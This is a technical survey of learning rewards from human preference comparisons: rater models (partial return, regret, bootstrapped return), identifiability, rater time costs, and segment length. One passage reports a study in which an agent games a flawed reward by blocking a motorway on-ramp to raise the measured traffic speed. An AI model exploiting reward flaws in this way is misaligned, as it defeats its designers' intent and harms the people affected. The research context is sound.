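|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds at the wall, crash now unavoidable | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Escapes a crash with a scrape | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Scrapes a wall needlessly | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Crashes unavoidably | −100 | 0 | −100 |

Raters who judge by regret and raters who judge by bootstrapped return both prefer the escape to the car speeding at the wall, but they rank the last two clips differently. A rater who judges by regret prefers the unavoidable crash, because the driver made no mistake, while a rater who judges by bootstrapped return prefers the needless scrape. The difference matters when clips begin in different states, as those of Christiano and colleagues usually did, because regret measures the driver against the best possible driver in the same situation. A rater who judges by bootstrapped return and wrongly thinks the speeding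 car can still brake will put its bootstrapped return at 0 instead of −100, and so prefer it to the escape.

In chess, where the only reward comes at the end, every clip that stops earlier has a partial return of zero, so the partial-return formula predicts that raters are equally likely to prefer either of two such clips. It makes the same prediction for clips of equal length when an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one two-step clip shows an agent heading for the goal and another shows it making only bad moves. Both have a partial return of −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4.

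When chance plays a part, a good decision can turn out badly, or a bad one well. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but if the ticket was a bad bet, buying it still has positive regret. The shortened formula for regret no longer holds in such cases because it includes the effect of luck. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats that formula with its sign reversed as a separate model, the *change in expected return*, which counts the winnings in the buyer's favour.

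### What partial return leaves undetermined

Knox and colleagues prove that when raters judge segments by partial return, even unlimited answers about every pair of segments of a given length can fail to determine which policies are best.

In their simplest example, an agent can play safe and get 0, or gamble, with equal chances of winning $w$ and losing 10. Gambling is better if $w$ is more than 10. A rater who never makes mistakes always prefers the win to the safe choice and the safe choice to the loss. The rater therefore gives the same answers for $w=9$ and $w=11$, although the best policy is different.

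The other example has no chance in it, and Knox and colleagues show how to build a version for any fixed segment length $n$. An agent at a junction can jump down a hole, which ends the episode at a cost of $F$, or walk $n+1$ steps to an exit at a cost of $x$ per step. Walking is best if $(n+1)x$ is less than $F$. But a segment is one step too short to show the whole walk. The most that walking can cost within a segment is $nx$. As long as this is less than $F$, an error-free rater puts every segment without a jump above every segment with one, and otherwise prefers fewer paid steps. The order is the same for every $x$ between 0 and $F/n$, yet the best choice changes at $F/(n+1)$. (The condition printed in the paper for the altered reward appears to contain a slip. This range follows from the construction.)

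Suppose segments last 20 steps, and the agent can either walk a corridor in 21 steps or jump for a penalty of 21. If the penalty per step is 0.99, the whole walk totals 20.79 and the agent should walk. If it is 1.02, the walk totals 21.42 and the agent should jump. A segment shows only 20 steps of walking, which total 19.8 or 20.4, so the rater prefers them to an immediate jump in both cases. Segments of 21 steps would include the whole walk, but the problem would return if the corridor were one step longer.

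Both examples assume that raters never err. If raters instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula, they prefer the 20 steps of walking to the jump 77% of the time when the penalty per step is 0.99 and 65% of the time when it is 1.02, so the two penalties can be told apart with enough answers.

Comparisons of equal-length segments cannot detect a constant added to the reward for every step, and random errors do not help. If that constant turns each step's penalty into a reward, the agent can avoid its goal forever. Knox and colleagues report that this problem "has arisen dramatically" in their own experiments. One remedy is to include pairs in which one segment reaches the end of the episode early and its remaining steps count as zero. If one clip shows three ordinary steps and the other ends after one, adding 2 to each real step raises their totals by 6 and 2, so the constant can change the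 answers.

Errors also don't help identify the discount factor $\gamma$ when segments are one step long. If an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step for a reward of 2, waiting is better when $\gamma$ is above one half. But the partial return of a single step is its reward, whatever $\gamma$ is, so the designer has to get $\gamma$ from somewhere else. Skalse and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the learner already knows $\gamma$.

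### What regret requires of the rater

Knox and colleagues prove that regret avoids all of these failures. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is a best action, and positive regret otherwise. With unlimited answers, the segments that raters never rank below any other are therefore exactly those made of best actions. These segments show which actions are best in each state, which determines the best policies. Any other reward and discount factor that predict the same answers must rank the same segments highest, so they lead to the same policies. The proof holds for every segment length and requires only that raters choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, so it also covers raters who never err.

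In the corridor, jumping has a regret of 0.21 when the penalty per step is 0.99. When the penalty is 1.02, jumping has no regret and starting to walk has a regret of 0.42, so the rater's preference reverses at the same point as the best policy. Adding a constant to every step's reward also affects the rater's preferences if it changes which actions are best.

This is demanding for the rater, who has to know the best action in every state they see and give decisions more weight than results. In the gamble with $w=11$, gambling returns 0.5 more on average than playing safe. A rater who judges by regret must therefore prefer a clip of an agent that gambled and lost 10 to a clip of one that played safe.

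Marklund and Van Roy object that people often don't know what the best action is, which is one reason to build AI systems. In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid. The rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right, close to the treasure, and so prefers a clip of the robot moving left. A learning system that knows there is a wall on the left and assumes the rater is well informed can explain this preference only by wrongly inferring a large reward on the left.

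The proposed remedy is to learn both $r$ and $V$ from the rater's answers. If two segments end in the same state, $V(s_L)$ cancels, so the answer depends only on the rewards. Answers about segments that end in different states then show what the rater expects from each state. In the grid example, the mistake goes into $V$, and the agent can discard it and plan with the correct map.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two assumptions. First, some reward function captures how the rater would rank complete, infinitely long futures, including uncertain ones. Second, the rater compares unfinished segments by imagining how each would continue, using one set of beliefs about how the agent and the world behave. These beliefs can be wrong, but they must imply that the starting state does not affect how often the agent visits each state in the long run. Some pair $(r,V)$ then fits all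 the rater's preferences, and in any pair that fits them, $r$ ranks complete futures as the rater would. Because the futures never end, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change their ranking.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated raters on a 5 × 5 grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed that it could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side. Their answers differed, yet the system recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though there were only 25 rewards and 25 values to learn. For this test, they had removed pairs that ended in the same state. When they multiplied the first rater's $V$ by 2, 4 or 8, learning slowed considerably, and making all segments end in the same state sped it up again. A designer who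 can choose where segments end could use this to reduce the number of choices needed.

Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens if the system assumes the wrong kind of rater. The table shows whether unlimited answers lead to a reward that matches the rater's goals. The entries for a rater who uses regret apply when the system knows how the environment works.

| The rater uses | System assumes partial return | System assumes regret | System assumes bootstrapped return |
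|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Segment regret | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption because partial return is the special case in which $V$ is zero everywhere. If the rater uses bootstrapped return but the system assumes partial return, the learned reward depends on which clips the designer shows. Suppose one action earns 0 and another 0.5, but most clips show the worse action leading to a promising state and the better one to a poor state. The system can then learn that the worse action is better, even if the rater's expectations are accurate. None of the three assumptions works for a rater who judges by regret and misunderstands the environment.

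### What people do

Knox and colleagues tested their proposal on people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants watched a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid and learned its rewards as dollar amounts. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the episode. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick, and some squares had a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. The participants drove the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. After removing people who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

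Because the researchers had taught the participants the reward, they could calculate each segment's partial return and regret and see which predicted the answers better. Regret did, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 on held-out answers, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses mean that the regret formula gave the participants' actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, and the partial-return formula about 54%. Even regret left most of the variation in the answers unexplained.

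There is more direct evidence that people look ahead. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects had improved more, a change that partial return does not measure. The rank correlation was at least 0.3.

Knox and colleagues also learned rewards from the answers. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret formula led to a near-optimal policy more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both always led to one. But partial return's results depended on a second batch of comparisons, which they had collected solely to improve them. Without this batch, partial return produced a policy worse than moving at random.

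The participants knew the reward and could see the whole map, but Knox and colleagues had designed it so that the best route was hard to find from most squares. Because nothing in the task happened by chance, the data cannot show whether people judged the quality of the decisions or the change in the van's prospects. For the same reason, the data cannot distinguish regret from bootstrapped return when both segments start in the same square.

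### Steering raters towards a formula

A designer could also ask raters to judge the way the formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery van. In one experiment, they displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it, which isn't possible in practice because it requires knowing the reward the system is supposed to learn. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two scores and had them practise with feedback. In a third, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?".

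The table gives the share of answers that match a rule of always choosing the higher partial return or the lower regret. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second for people steered towards that rule.

| Method | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
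| Training, then judging a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, regret matched people's answers better than partial return did. Steering people towards partial return worked every time. Steering them towards regret worked when they saw the score or had trained on the same game, but the other two methods made no significant difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people. In that experiment, people trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return (average difficulty ratings of 2.4 and 1.2 out of 7), but they agreed more with the rule they had learned (6.6 against 4.8).

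Changing the question is the easiest method and had the weakest effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return. The answers did not move significantly towards that way of judging, and moved towards regret instead.

Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the experiment that displayed the scores. Exclusions may also have made the groups less comparable. In the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded people for poor comprehension or inattention, which removed 9 of the 19 taught partial return but only 1 of the 11 taught regret.

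In the training experiment, people trained on partial return followed the formula closely, but the rewards learned from their answers often led to poor policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the undetected constant was the cause, because they had generated the segments from random moves and few of the segments ended early. When they added 50 simulated answers about pairs in which one van reached the destination early and the other was still driving, the results improved.

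### When a system learns advantage and calls it reward

The success of the partial-return formula is surprising if people judge by something close to regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Both formulas add up one number per step and put the difference between the two segments' totals into a logistic function. For partial return the number is the reward, and for regret it is the optimal advantage, $A^*$. A system that fits step scores to the answers of regret-based raters therefore learns $A^*$, even if its designer calls the scores reward.

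Training an agent on the exact $A^*$ as if it were the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. In every state the best action scores 0 and all others score less, so the highest possible return is 0, and the agent gets it by choosing a best action each time. The discount factor therefore no longer matters. Learning can also be easier, because in the car example the true reward arrives only at the crash, while the advantage assigns the loss of 100 to the moment when the driver makes the crash unavoidable. In simulations on 100 small grids, agents learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward.

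Estimation errors in the learned scores cause trouble when episodes can end at different times. If the scores are slightly too high, so that driving once around the block totals +0.1, an agent that maximises its total score will circle forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode as soon as it can, even in a task where it should keep going. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared agents trained on the learned scores with agents that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better.

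Adding segments that continue past the end of the episode, with a true reward of zero for each extra step, brought the best action's score closer to 0 in most states but did not remove the bias. Simply choosing the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, since a constant bias doesn't change which score is highest, and it needs no further training. However, advantages depend on how the environment works, so they may not carry over to a new one as well as a reward would. They also include the rater's mistakes, so in the treasure example the system would learn that moving left into the wall is a good action.

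### When comparing whole episodes removes the disagreement

The three formulas agree if raters compare whole episodes that begin in the same state, reach a terminal state and involve no chance. No reward follows a terminal state, so its value is zero, and bootstrapped return equals the ordinary return $R(\tau)$. Regret becomes $V^*(s_0)-R(\tau)$. When a rater compares two episodes, the starting value cancels:

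$$\text{regret}(\tau^2)-\text{regret}(\tau^1)=R(\tau^1)-R(\tau^2).$$

The designer then doesn't need to know which formula the rater uses. But if the episodes start in different states, only a rater who judges by regret allows for the harder start. If chance plays a part, only regret separates good decisions from good luck.

Whole episodes also resolve some of the identifiability failures. They show the entire walk down the corridor, and if their lengths vary, comparing them reveals a constant added to every step's reward. The gamble remains a problem because each of its episodes ends after one choice. An error-free rater who judges by return gives the same answers whether the prize is 9 or 11.

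*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the agreement between the formulas to justify comparing whole trajectories. Its method starts with a flawed, human-written reward and learns corrections from preferences. In one task, the written reward favours high average traffic speed, so the agent learns to block a motorway on-ramp so that nobody can merge.

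They had to decide how their simulated raters would judge. Since Knox and colleagues had found that regret predicts human answers better than partial return, simulated answers about short segments should follow regret. But regret requires the best achievable return from every state, which is very hard to compute in tasks with continuous states and actions. They compared whole trajectories that start and end in the same state, which let them use summed reward and still match the change-in-expected-return model. This is a reason to prefer whole episodes when a program supplies the answers, but it doesn't show that people would judge such long episodes by their total reward.

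Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that whole trajectories make credit assignment harder, and they suspect this caused some of the noise in their results. In their insulin-dosing task, an episode can last 5,760 steps, and each answer records only which of two such episodes was better.

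## What each format costs in human time

A program can compare two 5,760-step episodes instantly, but a person has to watch them. The best-known timings come from 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, whose contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair of one- to two-second clips. They answered 700 queries for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. According to a footnote, 5,000 answers cost about $36, based on five hours at the US minimum wage. The computing for one Atari agent cost about $25, so labour and computing costs were already close.

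The contractors could work this fast partly because they knew what to look for. Their instructions for a hopping robot were to check first whether its centre moved to the right, and to use its height to break ties. Christiano and colleagues asked them to play an Atari game for five minutes before rating it, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. Those five minutes add about a twentieth of a second per answer when spread over 5,500 answers, and three seconds when spread over 100.

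The instructions also asked raters to choose the clip "in which better things happen", judging only what it showed and ignoring how the agent had got into its situation. This amounts to asking for partial return, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later found that wording a question this way only partly shifts people's answers toward that measure.

Christiano and colleagues also ran the tasks with a simulated rater. On the robot tasks, a person's answer was worth between half and one simulated answer. On Atari, people often did about as well as a simulated rater that gave 40% fewer answers. A labour budget based on simulated answers may therefore need to be up to twice as large. One exception was a four-legged robot, where people did better than the simulated rater, apparently because they were told to favour a robot that was standing upright.

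In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) counted 750 answers an hour for 1.7-second clips, or one every 4.8 seconds. At that rate, 6,800 answers, the most they used, would take about nine hours. But a program gave the answers in most of their runs, so the hours they report for those runs are converted from the number of answers, not measured.

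### How clip length affects answer time

Christiano and colleagues tried different clip lengths and settled on one to two seconds. Raters needed a while just to understand the situation in short clips, while for longer clips, rating time grew roughly in line with clip length. Shortening clips below one or two seconds saved hardly any labour, so the team aimed for the shortest length at which rating time had begun to rise with clip length. They published no timings for the other lengths.

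They also found that the reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Single frames worked much worse than clips on the robot tasks and would have needed many more comparisons to match them. The single-frame test used 700 simulated answers, so it shows how much the model learned from the answers, not how long people would have needed to give them.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), people labelled every action of a game-playing agent, and most of them put the ideal pace at 1.5 to 3 seconds per action or slower. Of those who worked at one action every 1.5 seconds, 64% thought they would be less accurate at one per second, and 69% expected more mental strain. These are the participants' own estimates, but they suggest that judging even a single step takes a couple of seconds.

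Christiano and colleagues estimated how much more human time it would take to compare whole episodes, as Akrour and colleagues had done, than short segments. In the conference version of their paper, they write that whole episodes would need about ten times as much human time per answer. In the preprint, they write that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work in less than ten times the human time, which implies that each whole-episode answer would take more than ten times as much. Both figures are rough estimates, and Akrour and colleagues' experts were programs, so there was no human time to measure.

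### A formula for the cost of an answer

These findings suggest a simple formula. If each of the two clips shows $x$ seconds of behaviour, then

$$\text{time per answer}=c+kx,$$

where $c$ is the fixed overhead of understanding the situation and responding, and $k$ is the time spent for each second of behaviour.

As an illustration, let $c$ be 2.5 seconds and $k$ be 1. Nobody measured these values, but they are consistent with the three to five seconds per answer reported in 2017. A 2-second segment then takes 4.5 seconds to judge, so a rater can give 800 answers an hour. A 60-second episode takes 62.5 seconds, which allows about 58 answers an hour. The episode takes about 14 times as long, so it is the better use of a rater's time only if its answer provides more than about 14 times as much information. The next section discusses how much information an answer provides.

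In an hour, a rater watches about 58 minutes of behaviour when comparing long episodes but only 27 minutes when comparing two-second segments, because each new pair adds overhead.

The ratio of 14 depends heavily on how the designer sets up the task:

| Set-up (illustrative) | 2-second segment | 60-second episode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, normal speed | 4.5 s | 62.5 s | 14 |
| One after the other | 6.5 s | 122.5 s | 19 |
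| Side by side, double speed | 3.5 s | 32.5 s | 9 |
| Side by side, with 30 s to explain the choice | 34.5 s | 92.5 s | 2.7 |

Raters can also skip parts of an episode. If one robot falls over after ten seconds, there may be little reason to watch the remaining fifty. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that people comparing text also often decided before reaching the end, and skipped more words in the answer they rejected. Skipping saves time on long episodes, but raters can miss the context those episodes were meant to provide, such as the chart if they jump straight to the robot nurse handing over the pill.

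Higher pay raises the cost of both formats in proportion. At $7.25 an hour, the 2-second answer costs just under a cent and the 60-second one about 13 cents. If the task needs a specialist at $100 an hour, the same answers cost about 13 cents and $1.74. The cost ratio changes only if one format needs a specialist and the other doesn't.

Labour depends on how many seconds an episode lasts, and an episode with many steps can still be short. If the nurse acts ten times a second, its 60-step episode lasts six seconds and takes 8.5 seconds to judge, less than twice the time needed to judge a 2-second clip. A 38-step segment takes 6.3 seconds to judge, but only one such segment in 23 shows both the chart and the pill. A designer who cuts segments at random therefore saves 2.2 seconds per answer but loses nearly all the useful comparisons.

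### Timing people on whole episodes

Later studies timed people as they rated longer stretches of behaviour. None of them gave the same raters the same task at several lengths, so any estimate of the effect of length has to combine data from different tasks.

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) had people compare complete episodes of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. The episodes lasted up to eight seconds, and raters could play the two videos side by side. With a plain interface, 21 people took an average of 1,350 seconds to judge 115 pairs. That is 11.7 seconds per pair, close to the 10.5 seconds that the illustrative formula gives for an eight-second episode. In an earlier pilot, 12 people averaged about 26 seconds per pair over only 36 pairs. Practice may explain part of the gap, since the time per pair fell during the main study.

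Comparisons took far longer in *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). There, 65 online workers watched pairs of attempts at tasks in the video game Minecraft and chose the better attempt in each pair. Most of the attempts were by AI agents entered in a competition. The workers made 3,049 comparisons in 273 hours.

| Task | Time limit | Average human attempt | Average time per comparison |
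|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 3 min | 1.0 min | 5.0 min |
| Make a waterfall | 5 min | 1.4 min | 4.9 min |
| Build an animal pen | 5 min | 2.0 min | 5.3 min |
| Build a village house | 12 min | 6.5 min | 6.3 min |

The time limit for the house is four times that for the cave, but comparing house attempts took only 25% longer. A straight line fitted to the four average times gives a fixed overhead of about four and a half minutes, plus nine seconds for each minute of time limit. Four points are too few to fit a line reliably, and individual times varied widely. Still, the form itself must have taken much of the time, because workers also had to answer several other questions and write at least 100 characters to justify their choice. They can't have watched two 12-minute attempts in 6.3 minutes at normal speed, so many of the videos must have been shorter, or workers skipped parts of them.

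Milani and colleagues paid $3.75 per answer because they expected each to take 15 minutes. Answers took about five minutes on average, so the pay came to about $44 an hour. The whole collection cost $14,849. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an answer in 2017 cost about 0.7 cents. Each of Milani and colleagues' answers cost about 500 times as much, because it took roughly 85 times as long and the hourly pay was six times as high.

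Other kinds of video work show how much time human judgement can take. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), people chose between two written answers to a question about a very long video, with the evidence video beside them. Workers' median times were 7 to 11 minutes, and the study used 87 hours of labour. In *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing*, one rater spent about 100 hours scoring surgeons' skill and marking 2,507 errors in 266 minutes of video, which gives a $k$ of more than 22 minutes of work per minute of footage. Asking only which of two videos is better avoids most of this work but doesn't record where the errors are.

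### Questions that produce no usable answer

Raters spend time on pairs they cannot judge, too. Christiano and colleagues expected many "can't tell" answers for a balancing pendulum, for example, because it often left the screen. If raters give a usable answer to a fraction $p$ of queries, and giving up takes as long as answering, the cost of a usable answer is

$$\frac{c+kx}{p}.$$

*CLARIFY* (2025) tested this with real people, who compared segments of a simulated walking robot. When the system chose pairs on which its reward models disagreed most, people expressed a preference on only 53% of them, and 67% of those preferences matched the true reward. The paper's own method, which looks for pairs that people can tell apart, raised these figures to 63% and 87%. At an illustrative 4.5 seconds per query, getting one preference that matched the true reward would take an average of 12.7 seconds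 with the first method and 8.2 with the second. Each method had only three runs of 100 answers. The paper's main benchmark used a scripted rater that skipped close calls by rule, so it did not measure human labour.

In human tests for *CLARIFY*, people had the most difficulty when the two segments had similar returns, skipping more pairs and making more mistakes. *S-EPOA* (2024) reports the same decline in accuracy and says it can be especially severe when a system picks the queries it rates most informative. A method that needs fewer answers can therefore take more human time per answer.

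Neither of these studies varied segment length, which could affect $p$ in either direction. A longer segment leaves more time for a difference to build up, but also for good and bad moments to cancel out. Missing context can waste human time without producing any skips, because a rater who hasn't seen the nurse's chart may still pick a clip. That guess takes up rater time but gives the designer no information about which clip is better.

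In the Atari game Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its tiles. Christiano and colleagues' agent never learned to beat the first level with human raters, and they suspected that short clips of the game were confusing. Ibarz and colleagues compared two reward models on the same game, one trained on human answers and the other on simulated answers. Over 25 steps, the model trained on human answers missed fine distinctions that the other captured, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps, the difference hardly mattered, and both models tracked the true score well. Ibarz and colleagues' agent also learned from human demonstrations, so these results don't settle why the earlier agent failed.

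Ibarz and colleagues estimated raters' error rate at 5% to 10% across their games. Errors at this rate did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

### Agreement and fatigue

Surgeons have compared short and full-length video more directly than robotics researchers have. For *Development and validation of GLVS (Generic Laparoscopic Video Scoring System)*, two experts scored 17 recordings of keyhole operations, in full and in versions edited to four minutes. The scores were similar, with a correlation of 0.86. The experts generally agreed better with each other, and with their own earlier scores, on the short versions. But an edited video may keep important moments that a random clip often misses.

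*Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* offers less encouraging evidence. Two experienced surgeons rated only the first five minutes of each simulated operation, and their reliability score was 0.61. The researchers considered this low and suspected that the shortening had made accurate rating harder. Nobody rated the full versions, so the low agreement could just as well be due to the two surgeons, one of whom gave consistently lower marks.

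Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, warned that comparing two trajectories of agent behaviour could take more time and mental effort per answer, even if it reduces the number of answers. Mental effort is harder to plan for than time. By the illustrative figures, a person could judge either 800 new situations or 58 long videos in an hour, and it isn't obvious which is more tiring.

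Lyu and colleagues' raters grew bored comparing eight-second episodes. One person in the pilot called the work "incredibly tedious", and people who used the plain interface rated their boredom at 4.95 out of 7. When shown a pair again, they gave the same answer only 79% of the time. A second group used an interface that marked key moments such as collisions, chose the order of the pairs, and told people when to take a break. This group gave the same answer 89% of the time and was less bored, but took 39% longer. It was not significantly more confident than the group with the plain interface, so asking raters how sure they are may not identify the inconsistent ones.

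Raters can miss important events even when they see a whole episode. Another pilot participant didn't notice the robot knock the can lightly against the table.

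## How segment length changes what each answer teaches

A rater chooses between two options whether the clips are short or long, so each answer carries at most one bit of information. At the illustrative rates above, an answer about two 60-second episodes must still be about 14 times as informative as one about two 2-second segments to justify the extra time.

### What one choice reveals

Suppose one of two segments is better than the other by an amount $g$ at every step. After $L$ steps the gap in return is $Lg$, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the rater a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-Lg})$ of choosing the better segment. Statisticians measure how much such an answer reveals about $g$ by its *Fisher information*,

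$$I=L^2\,p(1-p).$$

With $n$ answers, the typical error in an estimate of $g$ is about $1/\sqrt{nI}$. The factor $L^2$ favours long segments, because a small difference per step adds up to a gap that the rater can see. The factor $p(1-p)$ favours short ones, because it falls from one quarter, when both answers are equally likely, towards zero as the growing gap makes the answer predictable.

For $g=0.1$, the two factors balance at about 24 steps:

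| Steps in each segment | Gap in return | Chance that the rater picks the better one | Answers needed to estimate $g$ to within about 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 40,100 |
| 10 | 1 | 73.1% | 509 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 91.7% | 228 |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% | 602 |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

A single answer about the 100-step pair still shows almost certainly which segment is better. But it doesn't show whether the gap is 10 or 20, and a designer who already expected the answer learns almost nothing from it. The size of a gap matters when an agent has to weigh one reward against another, as in the gamble where the best choice depended on whether the prize was 9 or 11.

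The same formula shows when the longer clips are worth 14 times as much of a person's time. If a robot acts ten times a second, the two clips last 20 and 600 steps. With $g=0.005$, an answer about the 600-step pair carries 163 times as much information as one about the 20-step pair, which easily justifies the extra time. Doubling the difference between the two behaviours to $g=0.01$ lowers that ratio to 9, so the 20-step pair then gives more information for the same amount of time.

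### Finding the step that mattered

This calculation is generous to long segments, because it assumes that the same difference runs through every step. Usually the designer wants to know the rewards of many different kinds of step. Let $\theta_j$ be the reward for steps of kind $j$, and let $\phi_j$ be the number of such steps in the first segment minus the number in the second. The gap is then $\sum_j\phi_j\theta_j$, and the information in one answer is the matrix

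$$p(1-p)\,\phi\phi^{\top}.$$

This matrix has rank one, so the answer constrains a single weighted sum of the rewards and leaves every other combination as uncertain as before. With 45 kinds of step and segments of equal length, it takes at least 44 differently composed pairs to cover every combination except a constant added to every reward, which equal-length comparisons cannot reveal. If two kinds of step always occur in the same proportion, no number of answers can separate their rewards.

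The other steps also add noise to the comparison. Suppose the robot that wipes a table for 1,000 steps knocks over a glass at step 400, which lowers its total reward by 1. Suppose also that the rewards of all other steps vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the rater never errs. If the rater compares a 20-step segment containing the accident with a 20-step segment without one, the accident segment loses about 94% of the time. If the rater compares whole episodes, the one with the accident loses only 59% of the time, because random variation over the 2,000 steps in the two episodes often outweighs the accident. If $p$ is the probability that the side with the accident loses, the number of answers needed to detect its effect is roughly proportional to $1/(p-\tfrac12)^2$, so comparing whole episodes takes about 25 times as many answers.

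However, only 20 of the 981 possible 20-step segments from that episode show the accident. If a program cuts segments at random, useful pairs are about 49 times rarer than with whole episodes. Comparing short segments then takes about twice as many answers in total as comparing whole episodes, although each answer covers one fiftieth as much behaviour.

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a learner that receives only a label for the final outcome. Such a learner can test whether a step was correct only by how much it shifts the distribution of outcomes. The paper contrasts this with labelling every $k$ steps and with labelling every step, which it calls the gold standard for credit assignment but expensive.

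### Rating every segment of an episode

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) worked out how the number of segments affects learning when every segment gets a label. They divided each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments. At the end of each segment, the agent receives either the segment's total reward with noise added or a thumbs up or down. The probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the total reward. They measured performance by cumulative regret (the return lost during learning), which is different from the segment regret of a clip.

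Their algorithm for thumbs up or down, SegBiTS, fits a reward to all the answers so far, adds random noise to it and follows the policy that is best under the noisy version. The noise is larger where the answers have revealed less, which leads the agent to try things it is unsure about. If no step's reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in either direction, the guarantee on cumulative regret contains the factor

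$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right).$$

With $H=100$ and $r_{\max}=0.1$, this factor is about 148 for a single rating of the whole episode and 1.65 for ten ratings of 10 steps each. Most of the reduction comes from the first few splits. Dividing the episode into five segments lowers the factor to 2.7, while going from ten segments to a hundred only lowers it from 1.65 to 1.05.

The exponential comes from the flat part of the logistic curve. Suppose a good policy earns 0.1 at every step and a slightly worse one earns 0.09, so their 100-step episodes are worth 10 and 9. A rater who judges whole episodes gives the good policy a thumbs down about once in 22,000 episodes and the worse one about once in 8,100. Almost every answer is a thumbs up, so telling the policies apart would take tens of thousands of answers. Ten-step segments of the same episodes are worth 1 and 0.9 and get a thumbs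 up 73% and 71% of the time, a difference detectable with a few thousand ratings.

Du and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the problem. They constructed a task like this one, in which the best action leads to a state that earns $r_{\max}$ forever and any other action leads to one that earns slightly less. On such tasks every algorithm has a cumulative regret on the order of at least

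$$\exp\!\left(\Big(\tfrac12-c_0\Big)\frac{H r_{\max}}{m}\right)\sqrt{|S||A|\,mK}$$

over $K$ episodes, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $c_0$ can be as small as one likes. The bound applies only once $K$ is large, and how large it has to be also grows exponentially with segment length.

More segments require more labels from the rater, and neither bound accounts for this extra work. If regret followed the lower bound with $c_0$ near zero, the number of labels needed to reduce the average loss per episode to a given level would be proportional to $m^2\exp(Hr_{\max}/m)$. For $Hr_{\max}=10$, this is smallest at five segments of 20 steps. Rating the whole episode would take about 120 times as many labels, and rating all hundred steps separately about 60 times as many. A designer who pays for each label should therefore use segments much longer than one step, even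 with a method whose guarantee keeps improving as segments get shorter.

When the agent receives a noisy total for each segment, the number of segments, $m$, barely matters. Du and colleagues' algorithm for this case has a regret of at most about $|S||A|\sqrt{HK}$ for large $K$, and no algorithm can do better than the order of $\sqrt{|S||A|HK}$. Neither bound depends on $m$, apart from a logarithmic factor. If each step adds independent noise with a variance of 1, the total for a 100-step episode has a noise variance of 100. The totals for ten 10-step segments have noise variances of 10 each, which also add up to 100. The finer totals show where in the episode the reward arose, but the agent only needs to estimate the value of whole episodes.

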